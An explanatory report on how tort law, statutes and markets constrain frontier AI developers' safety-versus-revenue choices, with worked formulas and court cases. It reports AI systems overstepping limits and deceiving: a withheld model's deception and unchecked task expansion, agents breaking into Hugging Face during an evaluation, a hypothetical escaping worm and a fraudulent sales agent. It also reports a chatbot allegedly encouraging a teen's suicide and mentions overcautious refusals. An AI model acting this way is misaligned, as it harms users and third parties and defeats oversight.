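# Do courts and markets stop AI developers from trading safety for revenue?

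## The trade-off between safety and revenue, and what it takes to constrain it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, often have to choose between earning money sooner and taking longer to test, restrict or secure a system. A developer faces a safety-versus-revenue trade-off when it can earn more, or earn sooner, by accepting a higher risk of harm to others. The developer collects the revenue, while much of any harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Courts, regulators, customers, employees, insurers and investors can each shift some of that loss back to the company. Company law limits how far directors may give up profit to avoid causing the harm.

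The release date is the most visible of these choices. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back. The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in a model that works on its own, and here it was almost the same trait as the hazard.

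Setting a launch date limits how long a model can be tested. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a typical dispute in which the company has promised delivery and reserved computing capacity, the safety team wants more tests, and the finance chief expects a revenue shortfall that quarter. Sharma wants boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effect on cash and pay. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an outside trust must both approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose unavoidable risks anyway.

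Some safeguards irritate paying customers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Monitoring can involve keeping customers' data, and businesses with confidential material may object. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, names data retention for the model Claude Fable as one of several reasons Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026, though he does not separate its effect from that of stronger competition. A company can also lose a customer entirely by restricting how its models are used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, recounts that after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic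 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

Outsiders know least about decisions on internal experiments, which involve unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned run on hold, and widened its automated monitoring. The monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no dollar figure.

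### The developers and their legal forms

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October to offer shares to the public, defines that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. A Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

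OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, is a PBC too. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the company adopted this form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

Google and Meta develop their models inside conventional listed corporations, which have no comparable duty to balance profit against a public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treats Anthropic's legal duty as more significant than OpenAI's foundation or Google's old motto "Don't be evil", and suggests that some investors might value the stock lower because of that duty. The article overstates the contrast with OpenAI, since OpenAI Group has the same corporate form as Anthropic.

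### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost of a firm's decision that falls on people outside the firm and its contracts. About 30% of Anthropic's share prospectus, some 69,800 words, concerns risk, but Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it presents the harms as possible costs to Anthropic. He contrasts this with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. Its entries include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label traumatic content.

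The gap is not evidence that Anthropic concealed anything, because those examples concern AI in general and a prospectus exists to warn investors. The company takes harm to a stranger into account when it may lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer. The part of the harm that becomes a cost to the company is called internalised harm.

Externalities can also be benefits, such as the good a model does for people who never bought it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model did, but earned nothing from these benefits, might hold back a product that would leave the public better off. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) raise this as an objection to liability, especially strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took due care.

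The law can make a company bear external costs through ex post liability, where a court orders payment after harm has happened. It can also use ex ante regulation, which consists of rules, reviews or approvals that apply beforehand, usually with fines for companies that ignore them. Van der Merwe and colleagues see several advantages in liability. It already exists, whereas the United States had little regulation of frontier AI when they wrote. Courts can judge each case on its facts instead of guessing what a fast-moving technology will need. Many courts across the states may also be harder to lobby than one agency, and a court can expect more care than the regulatory minimum. Van der Merwe and colleagues would still probably choose regulation if they had to pick one.

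Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes letting the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that opt in, and protecting certified developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such arrangements give a company less reason to exceed the standard, because meeting it is enough to keep the company safe from lawsuits.

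Developers can also impose checks on themselves in advance, though they can later change them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### Five conditions for an outside check

An outside check on a developer, whether from a court, a regulator or a customer, has to go through five steps before it can change what the company does next.

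1. Someone outside sees the decision. The public learned of OpenAI's two-week training pause because OpenAI announced it. Negligence law, which makes a company pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, can make matters worse here: van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company may avoid investigating or documenting a risk for fear of creating evidence against itself.
2. Someone links the decision to a harm. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login, she may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose.
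3. Someone puts a price on the harm. Courts are used to valuing injuries and damaged property. They have no ready way to value election interference or a degraded supply of information.
4. Someone collects. A victim has to sue or a customer has to leave, and the company has to have the money. Where the loss is spread thinly over many people in many places, each may find a lawsuit not worth the trouble.
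5. All this happens soon enough to affect the next decision. A tort claim can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach final judgment. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within three months of its predecessor.

A regulator can act without waiting for harm or proving what caused it, because it can act when a developer hasn't run a required test. But it has to know that the test is missing, and there has to be a rule that fits the current generation of models. Customers can act faster than courts or regulators, but they usually respond to harm they can notice.

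### The firm's calculation

A small model shows how much these steps matter to a company that looks only at money. Such a company delays a release if

d × (q × min(H, A) + R) ≥ C

where

- d is the cut in the probability of harm that the delay brings;
- H is the size of the harm in dollars;
- q is the chance that the harm leads to paid liability;
- A is the value of the assets that claimants can reach, so that min(H, A), the smaller of the two, is the most they can collect;
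- R is the business the company would lose if the harm occurred;
- C is the cost of the delay.

The left side is the company's expected saving from waiting. q falls when people fail to see a decision, trace a harm or bring a claim.

Suppose a delay costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm by one percentage point. Suppose also that q is 0.3, R is $10 billion, and the company's assets are large enough that A does not bind, which is generous for most companies. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real release. For scale, $2 billion is about 12% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026.

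The delay reduces expected harm by 1% of $500 billion, so society gains $5 billion. The company's own gain is 1% × (0.3 × $500 billion + $10 billion), or $1.6 billion. That is less than the $2 billion cost, so the company ships.

To find the chance of liability that would change its mind, set the two sides equal and solve for q. Dividing C by d gives $200 billion. Subtracting R leaves $190 billion, and dividing by H gives 0.38. Victims would have to succeed in 38 cases out of 100, up from 30, before the company waited. Other changes would work as well:

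| Change to the base case | Company's expected gain from delay | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6bn | $2.0bn | Ships |
| q rises from 0.3 to 0.38 | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | Delays |
| R rises from $10bn to $50bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | Delays |
| C falls from $2bn to $1.6bn | $1.6bn | $1.6bn | Delays |
| d falls from 1% to 0.5% | $0.8bn | $2.0bn | Ships |

The cost of delay depends heavily on whether rivals also wait, because a company that waits alone loses customers to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement could be hard to reach. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that it will not slow down by itself either. If everyone waited, C would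 fall, and the company in the example might delay even without a change in the law. A company also probably loses less by postponing a launch if it cannot serve more customers. OpenAI, for example, had halted new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its computers.

The company relies on its own estimate of d, and courts cannot correct that estimate by awarding damages more reliably. Even if q is 1, so that the company is certain to pay for everything, a company that believes the delay cuts the risk by only 0.3 points expects the delay to save it about $1.5 billion, and still ships. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. Similarly, the developers keenest to release may be those that most underrate the danger. A required test does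 not depend on the developer's optimism, and neither does a fine for skipping the test, if the regulator can impose it whether or not anyone is harmed. In the base case, a 50% chance of an $800 million fine would cover the missing $0.4 billion.

The formula understates the incentive that negligence law gives a company to test longer, because it holds q fixed even though longer testing also improves the company's defence against claims over any harm that still occurs. But it overstates the gain from delay by not discounting future damages. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of damages due in ten years is worth about 39 cents today, which would cut the company's gain from delay in the base case from $1.6 billion to about $0.7 billion.

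It also treats the company as a single profit-maximizer, but managers have their own motives. Some have pay or targets that depend on the launch. Others fear the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. OpenAI gave up its October launch without a court order, but it did so after staff resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The decision is equally consistent with a company protecting its business and with managers acting on conscience.

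Finally, putting a dollar figure on H assumes that money can compensate for the loss. Damages can restore a hacked company's finances but not the lives of people killed. Anthropic warns its investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and such harm might leave no one alive to claim damages.

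## What duties the law places on AI developers

The United States has no federal statute that sets a general safety standard for frontier models. A developer's duties come mostly from tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, and from a few recent state statutes. Tort law differs from state to state, and courts have decided little about general-purpose AI. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability applies if courts treat models as products. A court or legislature would probably have to extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to cover AI development.

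### Negligence and a missing week of testing

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Each of these has to be more likely true than not.

Everyone owes a general duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm, so duty is usually easy to establish when a person is hurt or property is damaged. Breach is harder to prove. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that a court compares the developer's staff with a reasonably prudent AI modeller, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry is careless. But the reasonable modeller does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

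Lawyers often express breach as a comparison of costs, after a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned in *United States v. Carroll Towing* that an owner owes a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For an extra precaution, P is the amount by which it would cut the probability.

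Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a developer drops the last week of safety testing before a launch, and that the week would have cost $150 million, mostly in postponed sales. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious undiscovered flaw. Another week of testing would find such a flaw 40% of the time, and a flaw that is missed leads to harm 25% of the time. The week would therefore cut the probability of harm by 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1 percentage point. If the harm would be $20 billion, the expected harm prevented (P × L) is $200 million. That is more than $150 million, so dropping the week is negligent. If the tests would find the flaw only 20% of the time, P × L falls to $100 million and dropping the week is not negligent.

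L in the Hand formula is the whole loss, including the part that the company will never pay. The company in the previous section's base case breached its duty of care, because the delay it skipped would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Skipping the delay was still more profitable, so a developer can gain financially from being negligent.

Jurors in negligence cases rarely see a formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed the risk was small. A victim who wants to argue from numbers will usually need the developer's own test records.

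A victim can prove carelessness and still lose by failing to prove that it caused the harm. In the example, another week of testing would have caught the flaw only 40% of the time, so the harm would more likely than not have happened anyway. Courts sometimes relax the causation requirement in such cases. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned a patient who had received an overdose of a prescription drug. A federal appeals court allowed an inference of causation where an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient with victims of AI who have strong evidence of carelessness. This prediction is based on other fields, because few AI cases have reached that stage.

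The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the breach. Choi thinks a developer would gain little by arguing that its model was too unpredictable for anyone to have foreseen the exact harm. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and the developer chose to release a volatile system.

Finally, a negligence claim requires an injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence. Likewise, no one can sue a developer for negligence over a reckless release that harms nobody. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and its protection against purely financial or emotional harm is much narrower.

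### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product. It is often called strict liability, although much of it resembles negligence.

In a design-defect case, courts commonly weigh the risks of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. In California, once the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Some courts instead ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect. In a failure-to-warn case, the defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable risk. If a developer instructs its chatbot to put great weight on pleasing the user, and the chatbot then confirms a psychotic user's delusions, a victim could claim that the instruction was a design defect and, separately, that the company failed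 to warn that the chatbot might do this.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is one, and a federal judge in Florida reached the same conclusion about a chatbot in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A California state court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, though it let the negligence claims continue. Choi points out that an AI system also looks partly like a service, because teams of people manage it continuously after release.

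Even if a court treats models as products, product liability may not cover purely internal use, such as a developer's own research, because it applies only to selling or otherwise distributing a product commercially. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when a thief steals a poorly guarded model, when a developer gives a copy to a trusted tester who turns out to be compromised, and when a developer publishes a model with no commercial motive. Negligence can cover all of these cases.

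He also doubts that "design" is what a jury should examine. A model's behaviour emerges from automated trial and error during training, and much of the developer's care goes into testing the model and watching how customers use it. If human reviewers miss the signs that a customer is planning an attack, there may be no better design that would have helped. A failed design claim can also defeat a negligence claim. In a case against General Motors, a California appeals court reasoned that a jury that found a car's design free of defects could not also find that the company had designed it negligently.

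### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries the danger causes, however careful they were. Courts reserve this rule for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, the factors are how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is common in the community. Frontier AI could arguably qualify, since only a handful of companies develop it and the risks may be very large.

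Two features of existing doctrine make it hard to hold AI developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts generally apply this rule to whoever uses a dangerous thing, not to its seller, so someone who blasts with dynamite is strictly liable but its manufacturer is not. And under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, it becomes harder to argue that developing one meets this definition, even if it is no safer.

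### Which rule suits frontier AI?

Weil (2024), in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to treat the creation of powerful and poorly understood AI systems like blasting, so that developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. His main complaint about negligence law is that courts examine too few of the defendant's choices. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects a developer that runs all the standard tests to escape liability in the same way, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer that follows best practice may still leave a lot of danger. If it has to pay for harm regardless, it has a reason to hold a model back when best practice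 is not good enough.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the decision to release a model negligent in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This answers Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover such decisions, but it doesn't show that courts will often apply it to them. Few drugs are too harmful for every patient, and it would be hard to prove that a frontier model with millions of satisfied users is too harmful for anyone to use.

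Ramakrishnan's other objection is that strict liability can make developers too cautious when their models benefit people who never pay them. In the earlier example, a week of testing would cost the company $150 million and avoid $200 million in expected harm. If the delay also deprived the public of $80 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, the total cost of waiting would be $230 million. Society would then do better if the model came out on time, and a court that counted the public's benefits would find no negligence. Under strict liability, the developer would still wait, because it would compare only its own $150 million cost with $200 million in damages. Ramakrishnan worries most about smaller versions of this choice, such as making a model refuse to discuss medicine doses because a few users might harm themselves.

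Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. But a general subsidy would not solve the problem of refused questions, because the developer would collect the money whether or not its model answered. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine a government agency administering that well. Limiting strict liability to plainly dangerous abilities avoids part of the objection, but someone then has to decide which abilities count. The ability to find weaknesses in computer code, for instance, helps both people who attack systems and those who repair them.

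Ramakrishnan would keep negligence and make it easier to prove. Under his "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to a jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. A court might find a malfunction if the behaviour would be a crime had a person done it, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. The doctrine extends *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets jurors infer negligence from the kind of accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. The doctrine would help victims who can't find an expert witness. Such witnesses are hard to find because many independent specialists used to work for the developers, may still hold their shares, or depend on them for access to models.

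The doctrine works best for blatant misbehaviour, such as a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself. A chatbot that gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis may not have malfunctioned in this sense, and neither has a model that competently helps a criminal who lied about his purpose. Victims in those cases would still have to show what the developer did wrong. Developers could also fairly object that "clearly flawed" is a vague test to apply after something terrible has happened.

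With the stronger version in place, Weil and Ramakrishnan would disagree mainly about developers that can prove they were careful. The two rules will usually give the same result if a model poses little danger once its developer has taken every reasonable precaution. If it is still very dangerous, Ramakrishnan expects courts to start treating the release itself as negligent, while Weil expects many victims to go unpaid. There is little evidence yet for either prediction. Ramakrishnan does not think negligence is enough in any case. He argued in 2024 that direct regulation of AI safety might be premature, but now considers it urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

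Choi focuses on the engineers who build AI systems, and thinks that talk of defective products and dangerous technology lets them dissociate themselves from the harm they cause. He suggests that courts might judge them as they judge doctors and lawyers, by the customs of their profession. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought has taken due care, even if most doctors disagree. Such a rule might suit a field whose methods change quickly and whose experts have not agreed on how to measure safety. Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability* that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks AI's norms are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law at all. Choi's approach would at least make experts describe their customs in court, and would hold engineers liable for practices that everyone considers unacceptable.

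A few companies racing one another set the customs of frontier AI. If all of them cut testing to a week, a week becomes the custom. Ordinary negligence law avoids this problem by letting a jury find the whole industry's practice negligent, and that power would be a lot to give up for flexibility. Ramakrishnan suggests a statute that would encourage developers to match their rivals' precautions. A developer that caused a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable rival used would face extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable.

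Ball is more doubtful about lawsuits in general. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he credits much of the American software industry's growth to its relative freedom from tort claims. Software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in programming. He expects judges to weaken this protection and fears they will go too far, as he thinks they did with physical products. He also thinks liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses.

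The essay proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use, dividing the risk between developer and customer. A florist would get more generous terms than a hospital. In exchange, the developer would receive protection from tort claims. A commenter identified the main weakness, which is that the hardest disputes involve an injured stranger who has no contract with anyone. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for third parties, but the stranger would have no say in the amount.

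Ball later proposed a certification scheme in which developers would earn protection from misuse claims by meeting a heightened standard of care. The public would benefit from that care before any harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit can only follow harm. The scheme's value depends on the certifiers, who would have a reason to be lenient because they would compete for developers' business. Ball therefore wants the government to supervise them.

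### Misuse, lost money and internal tests

If a developer releases a model without checking its safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a worm that damages thousands of computers, the developer will blame the criminal. That defence usually works only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies have themselves warned about serious misuse. A court could still decide that the developer owed no duty, much as courts have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences.

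The outcome of a victim's lawsuit may depend on how the criminal got the model. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax owed a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use, which is a helpful precedent for victims if the model was stolen. Victims have a harder case if the developer released the model publicly. If anyone can download the model and run it privately, victims may not even be able to show that the criminal used it.

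Product liability offers these victims less. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against a fertiliser manufacturer because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A model that does what its user asks may pass the same test. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities usually doesn't apply to sellers. If legislatures extended it to all misuse, a developer whose model taught someone to program would have to pay if that person later stole a stranger's cryptocurrency. Ball's certified developers would be immune from suits over users' misuse, so a victim could sue only the criminal, who may have no money.

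Suppose a carelessly tested sales agent, told to keep a business profitable, defrauds a customer. Lawyers call a financial loss like this, without physical injury or property damage, pure economic loss. Negligence law generally gives no remedy for it unless the parties have a contract or some other special relationship. In the classic case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants prepared a careless audit and a lender lost money by relying on it. New York's highest court refused the lender's negligence claim because it feared exposing accountants to unlimited liability. Product liability does not provide a remedy either, because it too centres on injury to people and property.

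One solution is to treat the model as an employee and hold the developer liable for its wrongs. That works poorly once the model has left the developer's control, because it no longer acts on the developer's behalf. Ramakrishnan prefers to widen the duty of care, so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs, such as fraud, if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by the same New York court, which allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank that allegedly knew, or should have known, that an employee might defraud an outsider, as the employee then did. A developer whose own tests reveal deception is in a similar position, though a court would have to extend the reasoning from employees to software.

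Choi's approach might lead to the same result, because the bar on recovering economic loss does not apply to professional malpractice claims. Courts would first have to accept that AI developers are professionals.

In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical worm, written by a model during a test, that escapes the test environment. Something similar happened two years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Product liability probably does not apply to such an incident, since the company was not distributing anything. Negligence law does, and foreseeability should be easier to prove now that such an incident has happened once.

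If an agent enters a company's systems without destroying anything, the company may still spend heavily on investigating the intrusion and securing itself. That spending can count as economic loss, which may make a claim difficult. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's tort claim over unwanted emails that had not damaged its computers. Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing a duty from the federal law against computer hacking, which could cover the intrusion if a person had committed it. Strict liability also fits existing doctrine best for internal tests, because the developer is using the dangerous thing itself and has not sold it to anyone, so the usual exemption for sellers does not protect it.

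### Statutes and their penalties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover internal use of models as well as releases. Catastrophic risks include a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The act lets each developer decide how much testing to commit to in its framework.

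Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar aims. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anthropic's $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue works out at about $7.6 million an hour.

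| Penalty | Share of the quarter's revenue | Time taken to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 0.006% | 8 minutes |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 0.018% | 24 minutes |
| $100 million (100 maximum fines in California) | 0.6% | 13 hours |

The hypothetical company in the previous section needed a 50% chance of an $800 million fine before it would delay its release. Both states' penalties are far smaller, but the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion each quarter, the limit would be about $2 billion.

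The state laws may have more effect through private lawsuits. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and SB 53's findings state that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A published framework also gives a victim's lawyer a written standard that the company chose for itself, so there is a risk that developers will respond by promising less.

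Another California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that they took reasonable care. The law may change little in practice, because Ramakrishnan found no case over dangerously misaligned behaviour in which a developer had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions, a defence that AB 316 still allows.

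Congress has not settled the question. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product-liability principles. A more recent discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. As described, the clause would fit the cases of the fraudulent sales agent and the escaped test agent better than deliberate misuse, where the model does what its user intended. Its effect would depend on whether victims still had to prove that the developer was careless.

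The EU has gone further by expressly treating software, including AI systems, as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover pure economic loss, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

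The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so if a country misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a developer and has to rely on existing national law.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have given people who sue over fault access to evidence about high-risk systems, and let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Only this proposal was dropped, although Ball's essay describes Europe's software liability rules as not applying to AI systems. A European whose loss falls outside the product rules, such as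 a business defrauded by a sales agent, still has to sue under national law, which varies by country.

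## What lawsuits against AI developers have done so far

Injured users, bereaved families and state attorneys general have tested some of these rules in court, mostly against OpenAI and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people chat with fictional characters. Character Technologies has settled its best-known cases. Dozens of suits against OpenAI remain open, and no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot developer was careless. The evidence that lawsuits restrain developers therefore consists of early rulings, a settlement of undisclosed size, and product changes that companies made while cases were pending. The plaintiffs' accounts below are allegations, except where a company has admitted a fact.

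### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. That October, about two years after the app's public launch in September 2022, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company and had since returned there. Garcia alleged that the company had offered children a chatbot designed to seem human and keep them talking, without adequate safeguards. She also alleged that the founders had left Google because it considered their earlier chatbot too risky to release. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

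Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, because she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Most of the claims against Google also survived.

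If the speech defence had worked, it could have defeated most claims over what a chatbot tells people, however careless its developer was. But the trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. OpenAI can still raise the same defence, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, predicts that it will.

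In January 2026, about three years and four months after the app's launch, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies presumably paid for some of the harm, but they did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they paid more than they had gained by launching without the safeguards.

The app had changed a good deal by then. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced notices directing users to a suicide prevention line and promised a stricter model for minors. In November 2025, while her case was pending, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, giving up part of its business.

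### The launch of GPT-4o

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the most direct legal challenge so far to a decision to launch early. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had killed himself that April after confiding in ChatGPT for months. In *Complaint* (2025), the family's lawyers, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, 15 months before the lawsuit.

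The complaint alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. The change allegedly compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and Altman is said to have overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. According to the complaint, an employee later said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The complaint also names unidentified investors as defendants for allegedly pressing OpenAI to launch sooner.

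The complaint cites the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion as one result of this decision. The rise is a poor measure of what OpenAI gained by hurrying, because investors were also paying for the rest of its business and its prospects, and a launch a few months later would presumably have brought in much of the same revenue.

The family still has to show that more testing would have made a difference. Their best evidence comes from a safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. In tests that asked one harmful question at a time, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, which are closer to how Adam used it, it scored 73.5%. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If OpenAI had run tests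 like these in 2024, it would probably have found the weakness quickly. However, it could argue that such tests were not yet established practice, so an extra month would have gone to the old tests and might have found nothing.

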